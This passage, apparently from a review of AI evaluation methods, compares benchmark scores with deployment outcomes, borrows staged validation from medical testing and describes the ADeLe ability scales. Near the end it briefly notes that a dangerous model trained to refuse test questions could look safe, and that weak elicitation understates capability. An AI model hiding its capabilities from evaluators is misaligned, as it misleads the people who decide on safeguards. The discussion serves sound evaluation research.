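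Ord's law is not exact for whole sets of tasks, because its fixed ratio of 0.32 does not hold across models. It still works as a rough guide near the 50% horizon, where doubling the length of a task roughly squares the chance of success. It is not yet known whether the failure rate is constant within a single task. Zhao proposes testing this by giving agents shorter and longer versions of the same task and running each version several times.

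## Do evaluation scores predict what happens in deployment?

Ord's law and its rivals describe how agents perform on METR's tasks. Buyers and regulators of AI systems want to know what will happen after release, when programmers, patients or scientists use them. Researchers can establish a test's predictive validity, the degree to which its scores forecast such outcomes, only by recording the scores, waiting for the outcomes and comparing the two. They can't establish it by reading the test items, however realistic those look.

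Image classifiers' rankings carried over to new data better than their scores did, and the same may be true of deployment. A coding agent that solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks may not fix 60% of the bugs in a company's own software, but it may fix more than an agent that scored 50%.

### Choosing an outcome

Researchers should choose the outcome, which psychometricians call the criterion, before they see any results, because two measures of the same work can give opposite results. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) found that when developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but took 19% longer to finish. A study that counted only lines of code would have reported a gain in productivity.

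The outcome also has to come from outside the test, and many claims about real-world performance don't meet this condition. *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026) reports "high predictive validity" for its short tests of how models handle long documents, because scores on two of them correlated at 0.94 and 0.95 with average scores on existing benchmarks. *TRUEBench* (2025), which tests models as office assistants, supports its claim to measure real-world usefulness by comparing its rankings with those of other benchmarks. The rankings correlated at over 0.9 with those of two knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, but at only 0.74 with those of Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. These correlations are evidence of convergent validity, or agreement with other measures, but they don't show whether a high-scoring model would be useful in an office.

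Finally, a study needs enough systems to give a precise estimate. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) discusses data from Patel and colleagues on how well agents' public scores predicted their scores on private tests. In one subset of 13 results, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.64 to 0.45, so the relation could have been strongly negative or moderately positive. This was a comparison between tests, which is easier to arrange than a comparison with real use.

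### Why the best models are the hardest to tell apart

Even a large study can find only a weak correlation between benchmark scores and success in deployment if it compares only leading models. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 across models of all strengths. Squaring it gives the share of the variance in success that the scores account for, which is 64%. Everything else, such as product design, accounts for the other 36%.

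Now a buyer looks only at leading models, whose scores are spread a quarter as widely. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so the variance the scores account for falls from 64 to 64/16, or 4, while the other 36 stays the same. The scores' share of the total falls to 4/40, or 10%, and the correlation falls to √0.10, or about 0.32.

The score differences between leading models are now small compared with everything else that affects success in deployment, so scores correlate less with success. Psychometricians call this range restriction. The test has not become worse, since each extra point still goes with the same average gain in deployment, but the remaining correlation is hard to detect. Among ten models, a correlation of 0.32 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.79.

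The correlation between benchmark scores and deployment outcomes depends partly on how much the tested models differ. A benchmark can still be useful if the correlation is weak among leading models, while a strong correlation across tiny and enormous models does not show that the benchmark can help a buyer choose between the top two.

Very few published studies estimate how strongly benchmark scores relate to real outcomes across models. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) comes close. It asked language models to predict how much money new ventures would raise, and measured each model's success by the rank correlation between its predictions and the sums raised. It then used regression to relate this success to scores on three benchmarks. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-level questions, seemed to matter, but scores on the tests of broad knowledge and programming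 did not. The study is unusual because the outcome was a real event that the test developers did not control. But strong models tend to do well on all three benchmarks, so a regression can't easily separate their effects. Predicting investment is also a narrow task, so the result may not apply to other uses.

The main studies of realistic use each include too few models to estimate how strongly evaluation scores correlate with outcomes. They show only how far an outcome can fall short of what one would expect from the scores.

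### Two explanations for a gap

When a model with high scores disappoints its users, the test may have measured the wrong thing. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) notes, for example, that many benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong and ignore the size of the errors. Two assistants that each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 tasks have the same accuracy, but the costs of their mistakes can differ greatly. If every mistake by the first costs $10, the total is $500. If one of the second's mistakes costs $100,000 and the rest cost $10 each, the total is $100,490.

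The test may instead have measured the model correctly, while the outcome depended on the users and the setting. Researchers can help separate the two explanations by giving the model the users' task to do alone. If it succeeds, the trouble probably arose in use; otherwise, the test missed something about the model.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified grades fixes with automated tests, but in a real project, a maintainer also reads the code and decides whether to accept it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 fixes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each fix.

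They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them, so acceptance is itself a noisy criterion. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After the adjustment, acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

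No user affected the result, so this gap fits the first explanation. The automated tests did not check whether the code was readable or followed the project's standards, and some fixes that passed did not solve the problem or broke other code. OpenAI found that the tests can also reject valid code. METR saw this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, but it assumes in its main analysis that this never happens.

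METR does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review, and better prompting might fix many of the problems. METR also doesn't dispute that the benchmark is useful for comparing models. It found weaker evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than the scores, by 9.6 points a year. This difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

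### Developers who work with AI

Becker and colleagues, also at METR, studied people and AI working together. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

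Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time per task by 24%. Economics experts predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. AI increased the time by 19%. Afterward, the developers still believed that AI had reduced it by 20%, so a survey of users would have been a poor substitute for measuring the time.

Many people had expected leading models to speed up programmers, because the models could already complete 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Becker and colleagues found a slowdown instead, and there is some evidence that both the AI and the setting contributed to it. The AI was not very reliable on these large projects, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was also greater on tasks the developers knew well, where they needed less help. Becker and colleagues investigated 21 possible causes and found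 evidence for five, but the trial was too small to test each one separately. They warn that AI might save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Developers who returned for the follow-up | −18% | −38% to +9% |
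| Newly recruited developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates point toward a speedup, but both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed some of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to join. It believes that AI was saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say how much. As AI tools become more useful, fewer people will agree to work without them, so researchers will lose the comparison they need to measure the benefit.

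### Patients who ask a chatbot

A medical study separates the two explanations most clearly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of an illness. They had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

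When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Transcripts show where the conversations went wrong. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, users often left it out of their final answer. Models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct, so users had to choose among them without medical training.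 The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether existing tests would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when they used the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while its users scored below 20%. Noise may explain some of the lack of correlation, because a few conditions had very small numbers of questions. Tinnitus had six, which gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points for a score of 80%.

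Simulated patients were not much better at predicting the results. The researchers replaced each participant with a language model and compared the simulated and real outcomes for each illness. If the simulation had reproduced the differences between illnesses exactly, the regression coefficient would have been 1. For choosing what to do, it was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. For naming conditions, it was between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation had no predictive value for that task. These coefficients compare ten illnesses within each model, so they can't show which model would serve patients best.

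The models succeeded alone, so the second explanation fits well, at least for naming conditions. But doctors also have to ask about symptoms that patients don't think to mention, and a chatbot for patients needs the same skill. Whether MedQA measured the wrong thing therefore depends on what its scores are used to claim, since it may be a good test of medical knowledge but a poor test of the ability to advise a patient.

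The study used models from 2024 and imaginary illnesses, and newer models might ask better questions. Results also depend on who the users are. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical training may help people use a model's suggestions, though the two trials also differed in their cases and tasks. However, Bean and colleagues cite another study in which language models barely improved the diagnoses of qualified physicians.

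### Novices in a laboratory

Governments worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons, partly because models now beat experts on several biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that represent steps in making a virus. Half could use language models and the internet, and the other half had only the internet.

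Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to compare how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of 77 did so with language models (5.2%), and five of 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62). They had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without.

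Other results suggest a small benefit. People with language models were ahead of those without them at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, the researchers added a statistical model that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues offer versions of both explanations. Experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language, and the benchmarks do not test manual skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show how to do things that are hard to describe. The users may also not have used the models as well as they could have. About 40% never uploaded an image, for example. But people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

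*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%, which makes it less likely that novices simply can't use the models. The contrast suggests that part of the gap comes from the physical work, which benchmarks leave out. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison can't establish this.

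### Research without a fixed target

Developers often test whether AI can do AI research by asking agents to improve a number, such as the speed of a training program. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a less artificial task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for computing. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper.

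The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up promising ideas after small, weak experiments. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course. Another run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems.

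The agents worked almost entirely alone, so the users' involvement can't explain the result. Tests with a fixed target seem to miss the judgment that open-ended research requires, such as knowing when to start again. The evidence is thin, however, because it covers only two questions, and the reviewers had already answered both in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Ordinary peer review would have been a weak criterion too. In experiments by NeurIPS, two committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

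### Rules for better trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines, grouped under five principles, for trials that randomly give some people access to AI and compare their results with those of others.

| Principle | A danger in AI trials | What researchers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | AI makes work longer or faster but not better | Measure the ability of interest, not just a convenient proxy |
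| Internal validity | People in the control group secretly use AI, or the model changes during the trial | Monitor AI use and keep to one version of the model |
| External validity | Participants know more about AI than the people who will use it | State which people, tasks, settings and systems the result covers |
| Statistical conclusion validity | The sample is too small, or researchers try many analyses | Require p < 0.005 for new claims, and report effect sizes with confidence intervals |
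| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Nobody else knows the prompts, settings or model version | Share data and methods, and let outsiders check them |

Under the stricter statistical threshold, a difference counts as strong evidence only if chance alone would produce one at least as large in fewer than 1 in 200 trials. The confidence interval for the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found implies a p-value of about 0.03, so under the guidelines the evidence would count as suggestive rather than strong.

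The guidelines also recommend randomizing whole groups when people might influence one another. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial that took a similar approach, randomizing 103 clusters of clinical officers across more than 9,000 patient visits. If the researchers had randomized patients instead, an officer could have applied what they learned from the AI to patients in the control group.

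A realistic trial may have good reasons to break a rule. Hong and colleagues let participants use new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 around the sixth week. This makes it harder to say which model caused an effect, but someone with bad intentions would also switch to the newest model. Bean and colleagues' departure is harder to defend. They registered their trial in advance but added the comparisons with MedQA and simulated patients afterward, so their findings on predictive validity need a planned replication.

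Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research, as their text states. The guidelines also can't make trials much faster. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the results in February 2026, after developers had released several generations of newer models. If researchers knew how scores relate to outcomes, and that relation stayed the same across generations, buyers could estimate on release day how useful a new model will be. Trials of one model at a time can't establish that relation unless researchers use the same tasks and outcomes often enough to combine the results.

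## What can AI evaluation learn from the way medical tests are validated?

Trials of medical tests are also slow, so researchers usually put a new test through a series of studies, starting with cheap ones, and only promising tests reach a large trial. Weidinger and colleagues looked to the staged testing of drugs, but an AI evaluation is more like a blood test for cancer, because both are meant to find something hidden.

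### Five phases of a cancer test

*Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer* (Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues, 2001) divides the development of a screening test into five phases. A biomarker is a measurable sign of disease, such as a protein in the blood.

| Phase | Question | Study | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploration | Does the biomarker differ between tumors and healthy tissue? | Compare tissue samples | There is no lead to follow |
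| 2. Clinical test | Can a simple test tell people with cancer from people without it? | Test both groups | The test can't detect even established cancer well enough |
| 3. Stored samples | Does the test turn positive before symptoms appear? | Test blood that people gave years before their diagnosis | The test finds cancer too late to help |
| 4. Screening | How many cancers and false alarms does the test produce? | Screen apparently healthy people and investigate the positives | There are too many false alarms, or treatment can't help the people it finds |
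| 5. Cancer control | Does screening reduce deaths? | Randomly assign people to screening or no screening | Finding these cancers doesn't benefit the population |

A test can do well in phase 2 and still be poor at early detection, because the patients in phase 2 already have a diagnosis. Pepe and colleagues give the example of PSA, a protein that doctors measure to look for prostate cancer. If the cutoff is set so that 5% of men without cancer get a false alarm, PSA detects roughly 80% of cancers at diagnosis, but only 60% two years earlier and 40% four years earlier.

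In phase 4, researchers can't immediately tell how many cancers the test misses, since it would be unethical to biopsy everyone who tests negative. Phase 5 is the most expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in deaths from a cancer, researchers need a trial in which about 650 people die of it.

### Earlier diagnosis without fewer deaths

Screening with CA125, a protein that ovarian cancers often release into the blood, did well until the last phase. According to *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial*, large studies in the 1990s showed that it could find cancers before women had symptoms. The trial then randomly assigned 202,638 women to one of three groups: yearly CA125 blood tests, followed by an ultrasound scan if the level rose suspiciously; yearly ultrasound alone; or no screening.

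Adams (2009) reported that in the first round, the blood test and follow-up scan together detected 89.4% of cancers (the sensitivity) and cleared 99.8% of women without cancer (the specificity).

In *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up*, Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2021) followed the women for a median of 16 years. Compared with no screening, the blood test led to 47.2% more diagnoses at stage I, the earliest stage, and 24.5% fewer at stage IV. Yet 0.58% of the women in this group died of ovarian or tubal cancer, compared with 0.61% of unscreened women, a difference that chance could easily explain. Diagnoses at stages III and IV combined had fallen by only about 10%, which was not enough to save a detectable number of lives.

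Results from a trial of Galleri, a blood test for many cancers at once, were similarly disappointing in 2026. Among about 142,000 people in England, the test did not significantly reduce combined stage III and IV diagnoses, the trial's main goal. GRAIL (2026), which makes the test, emphasizes that stage IV diagnoses of 12 cancers fell by 22% in the second year of screening and 26% in the third. It expects more late cancers to appear in the unscreened group over time. That may happen, but the CA125 trial also found fewer stage IV cancers without a significant fall in deaths. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, reports that an editorial published with the results judged Galleri not ready for population-wide screening.

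### From a working sensor to a better outcome

Researchers have more to check when software turns a raw signal into a medical measurement. *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) describes three stages of checking, with examples such as a motion sensor that measures walking speed.

Verification checks whether the sensor works. Engineers can shake it on a bench at a known acceleration and compare the readings. If the readings are wrong, nothing later in the process can be trusted. Analytical validation checks whether the software correctly turns those readings into a walking speed. Researchers test this by having people wear the sensor and comparing the speeds with those from a clinical timing system. If the sensor works but the speeds are wrong, the software is probably at fault, or it doesn't suit the people wearing the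 sensor. Clinical validation checks whether the measurement answers a medical question, such as whether walking speed predicts dementia in older patients. A device that fails at this stage may still measure walking speed accurately, but doctors can't use it to predict dementia.

Even a valid measurement may not improve anyone's care. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) therefore covers each stage from producing a medical image to its effects on patients and society.

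| Level | Question | Typical study | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Is the image good enough? | Measure its sharpness and consistency | Doctors can't rely on the image |
| 2. Accuracy | Does the reading of the image match the disease? | Compare it with a trusted method, such as examining tissue | Doctors miss disease or see it where there is none |
| 3. Diagnosis | Does the image change the doctor's opinion? | Record the opinion before and after | The image adds nothing, or the doctor ignores it |
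| 4. Treatment | Does the treatment plan change? | Compare plans before and after | The doctor learns something but does the same thing |
| 5. Patient outcome | Are patients better off? | Run a randomized trial or model the outcomes | The new treatment plans don't help |
| 6. Society | Are the benefits worth the cost? | Compare costs and benefits | The money could do more good elsewhere |

Fryback and Thornbury consider success at each level necessary, but not sufficient, for success at the next. In *Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests*, Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt (2009) review 19 such schemes and warn against treating them as a fixed sequence. In the early 1970s, for example, researchers at the University of Michigan wanted to know how X-rays of the urinary tract changed treatment plans, but doctors balked at making a plan before seeing the X-ray. Lijmer and colleagues doubt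 that such studies are necessary, because a doctor who ignores a result may be wrong. They also think evidence of accuracy can sometimes replace a trial, if the disease is well defined and has an effective treatment.

### How often is an alarm right?

How far a regulator should trust a particular test result depends on how common the capability being tested for is, as well as on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a test for a dangerous capability has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 5% of AI systems have the capability. Of 2,000 systems, 100 have the capability, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 95 of the 1,900 without it. Only 90 of the 185 flagged systems, or 49%, have the capability.

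The test clears 1,815 systems, of which 1,805 (99.4%) are harmless. That percentage is high largely because 95% of all the systems tested were harmless.

The share of alarms that are right is the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of systems that have the capability. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared systems that are harmless. The negative predictive value changes with the base rate, even if the test stays the same.

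| Systems with the capability | Alarms that are right | Clearances that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 49% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 82% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 90% |

If dangerous capabilities become more common, alarms will be more believable, but a clearance will be less reassuring.

Small differences in specificity matter greatly when the condition is rare. In the first round of the ovarian cancer trial, specificity was 98.2% for ultrasound alone and 99.8% for the blood test with a follow-up scan. But the positive predictive value was only 5.3% for ultrasound, compared with 43.3% for the blood test and scan. Nine times as many women had surgery after ultrasound alone (1.8% compared with 0.2%), although the two methods found similar numbers of cancers.

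AI testers could also follow up an alarm with a second test. If they ran an equally accurate test on the 185 flagged systems in our example, it would flag 81 of the 90 dangerous ones and about five of the 95 harmless ones. About 94% of the final alarms would be right, but the two tests together would miss 19 of the 100 dangerous systems instead of 10. These figures also assume that the tests make independent errors, but two biology quizzes might flag the same harmless models because those models know a lot of biology.

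*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses an argument by Righetti that has a similar asymmetry. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help a novice make a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. In medical terms, a biology quiz used to screen for dangerous models has high sensitivity but low specificity. The high sensitivity depends on good elicitation, though. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that evaluators often assume, without saying so, that a model is safe if they can't get it to perform well on their tasks. If someone else could get the model to perform better, the test's sensitivity is lower than the evaluators think.

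### A dangerous-capability test in stages

Several AI researchers have proposed testing AI in stages, as medicine does. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends testing a medical AI system first on data held back from its training set, then on data from other patients, and finally in routine care at several clinics. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) sorts studies of medical agents into five levels, from static benchmarks to tests in working clinics. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) proposes four phases for AI that defends computer networks, from small tests of the basic design to monitoring after deployment.

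Staging is harder for dangerous capabilities, because testers can't let the harm happen to check their predictions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a biological weapon. Testers can't ask an amateur to build one with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen.

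Suppose testers use written questions to find out whether a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The table adapts the medical stages to this test, and its last column is partly a matter of judgment.

| Stage | Evidence it would require | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Correct answer keys, a working harness and consistent grading | The methods exist, but many benchmarks still contain errors |
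| Known cases | The test separates models that have the relevant knowledge from models that lack it | Partly reached: more capable models generally score higher, but this may reflect general knowledge |
| Early warning | Scores rise well before models can give novices real help | Not reached, because testers don't know when real help begins |
| Accuracy | Models with higher scores help novices more in a laboratory | Barely begun: trials have compared people with and without AI, not many models with one another |
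| Decisions | Results lead developers to add safeguards or delay a release when they should | Developers' safety plans use such tests, but this doesn't show that their decisions are better |
| Outcome | Testing reduces harm | Not reached, and a direct trial would be unethical |

For the second stage, testers could create known cases by training one copy of a model with the relevant biology and another without it. A good test should tell the two copies apart. But success would show only that the test detects knowledge, just as a phase 2 cancer study shows only that a test detects established disease.

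The early-warning stage corresponds to the PSA study of stored blood. Developers look for precursor capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous one, and leave a safety buffer between the two. *Declare and Justify* notes that this assumes the gap is long enough for evaluators to catch the precursor and stop development. Researchers could check the assumption by running today's test on stored older models. They would still need to know which model first gave novices substantial help.

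Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is relevant to the accuracy stage. As with CA125, progress on earlier steps did not lead to a clear improvement in the final result, although the trial was small. Even the trial's core tasks were safe substitutes for making a dangerous virus.

### Where AI differs from medicine

The greatest obstacle is often the lack of a reference standard, a trusted way to tell whether a system really has the capability. Medicine has only partly solved this problem. According to Lijmer and colleagues, researchers can sometimes build a substitute from other information, but they need a different approach when no standard is generally accepted. Goldsack and colleagues advise relying more on whether the measurement predicts a clinical outcome. For AI, this would mean more laboratory trials with safe tasks. Goldsack and colleagues also warn against checking each new device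 only against the previous one, because errors can build up from one device to the next. Validating a new AI benchmark only by its correlation with old ones carries the same risk.

AI testers have an advantage over doctors because they can investigate a model that passed a screening test as thoroughly as one that failed, without the risks of surgery. They could therefore look directly for dangers the screening test missed, at least where a more thorough test exists.

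There are also few independent models. If a test flagged nine of ten known dangerous models, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to nearly 100%. Testing a hundred adapted copies of those models would add little information. More human participants would give a better estimate of how much one model helps people, but not of how well the test works across models. Researchers who study rare cancers face a similar shortage and rely on shared collections of stored samples. Developers could make old models available to testers in the same way, though this would not create more independent ones.

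Testers can handle rapid change more easily if they distinguish changes in the test from changes in the model. Goldsack and colleagues recommend repeating only the checks that a change could affect. If new software processes the same sensor data, researchers can validate it on data they already have. Similarly, AI testers who replace a grader can regrade stored answers, but those who replace the harness need to run the model again.

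A new AI model is like a new kind of patient, so a test that worked on last year's models may need new evidence of accuracy this year. Goldsack and colleagues give the example of a step counter that works for college athletes but probably won't for people with a walking disorder. Hunink and Krestin, cited by Lijmer and colleagues, complained that accuracy studies of medical images often come too late to influence decisions, and proposed developing, assessing and introducing the technology at the same time. AI testers can also prepare in advance. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical study, recommends dividing effort between tests near the current limit of AI capabilities and tests for more severe dangers.

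Medicine offers less help with systems that developers can train on the test, because a tumor doesn't change when a patient learns how the test works. Training a harmless model on the questions could make it look dangerous, while a dangerous model could look safe if it has been trained to refuse them. A low score that comes from refusals, like Claude Sonnet 4.5's on WMDP, may show that the safeguards work, but it is poor evidence of what the model could do if someone removed them. Testers would have to measure safeguards and capability separately, and keep the questions secret as examiners do.

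## Should evaluations measure general capabilities or performance on particular tasks?

Testers use biology quizzes to measure a general capability, such as a model's knowledge, and laboratory trials to measure how well people do a particular job with the model's help. Evaluators disagree about which kind of measurement a mature science should be based on.

Those who favor measuring general capabilities want a small set of scales that explain why a model succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. They would consider the science successful if these scales predicted results on untested tasks. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has argued for this since at least 2017, when he published an article on moving from "task-oriented to ability-oriented measurement".

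Those who favor evaluating performance on particular tasks want a test to be a representative sample of the work a system will do. They consider a test successful if its score matches the system's success rate in that work, and they make no claims about other work.

### A sample of the work

Suppose an insurer wants a model to settle claims. Its records show that 80% of claims are routine, 15% are disputed and 5% involve an injury. It gives the model 100 past claims of each type, and experts find that the model handles 95, 70 and 40 of them correctly. The insurer then weights each result by how common that type of claim is:

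0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 70% + 0.05 × 40% = 88.5%

The standard error is about 2 percentage points. Giving the three types equal weight would produce a score of 68%, so the score depends on the mix of claims as well as on the model.

If a storm changes the mix to 50%, 30% and 20%, the insurer can recalculate the success rate as 76.5% without any new tests. But if it starts selling pet insurance, its sample provides little evidence about the new claims, and it has to collect another one.

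The main complaint of those who favor measuring capabilities is that benchmarks can't fully describe a general-purpose model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, gives two reasons. Problems in real use may be harder or easier than those in the benchmark, and nobody can test the model on every task people might give it.

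### How ADeLe works

Their alternative is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It rates how much each test item demands of whoever answers it, and then finds the level of demand that a model can handle. The method has five steps:

1. **Write the rubrics.** Each of 18 rubrics describes one kind of demand at levels from 0 to 5+, with three example items per level. Eleven cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, meaning how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long the task takes.
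2. **Rate the items.** GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. A separate figure, unguessability, records how hard each item is to get right by guessing.
3. **Plot success against demand.** The model answers the items, and testers plot its success rate at each level of a demand. At level 4 of natural science knowledge, for example, they use only items on which no other demand is above 4.
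4. **Read off the ability.** Testers fit an S-shaped curve to these points. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
5. **Predict new results.** A statistical program called a random forest, which combines many decision trees, learns from the model's past results how the ratings relate to success. It then estimates the model's chance of success on each new item.

Volume has its own rubric because long tasks can make a model look less capable than it is. If an item contains ten easy additions and gives credit only when all ten are right, a model has more chances to make a mistake than on a single addition, but it needs no more skill with numbers.

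In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference between ability and accuracy with Llama-3.1-405B, an open model. On the 3,785 items used for its natural science curve, it had an accuracy of 62% and an ability of 4.3. If testers repeated all the level 5 items 500 times, its accuracy would drop below 40%, because most of the test would be very hard. Its ability would stay the same, because its success rate at each level would not change.

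The calculation also needs results from only one model, because ADeLe gets the difficulty of its items from the rubrics. Item response theory estimates difficulty from models' answers, so it needs results from many models.

### One item and one model

One item in ADeLe, about a 58-year-old man, comes from MedCalcBench, a benchmark of medical calculations. The table shows the item's ratings on six of the 18 demands, next to the ability profile of an imaginary model. In that profile, only the natural science ability of 4.3 is a real result, taken from Llama-3.1-405B. The last column applies the Rasch formula to the gap between ability and demand.

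| Demand | Level of the item | Ability of the model | Chance of success if only this demand mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science, including medicine | 5 | 4.0 | 27% |
| Natural science | 4 | 4.3 | 57% |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 5.0 | 88% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4.5 | 92% |
| Everyday knowledge | 0 | 5.0 | 99% |

If the model gets the item wrong, the profile suggests that it lacked medical knowledge rather than arithmetic skill. The developer could not learn this from a single accuracy score.

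Combining the six chances into one prediction is harder. Their average is 74%, which seems too high, since everyday knowledge can't make up for missing medical knowledge. Multiplying them treats each demand as a separate hurdle and gives 10%, which is probably too low. Zhou and colleagues tried several kinds of average over all 18 demands and the chance of guessing. The best one separated successes from failures fairly well, but the random forest did better because it learns from data how the demands combine.

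### How well does it predict?

Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions on 15 language models, from OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to its reasoning model o1. They scored the predictions the same way Desai and colleagues did, by how well the predictions separated successes from failures. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

They first predicted results on new items from tasks the program had already seen, then on tasks it hadn't seen, and finally on benchmarks it hadn't seen. The table gives averages across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

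| Information used for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
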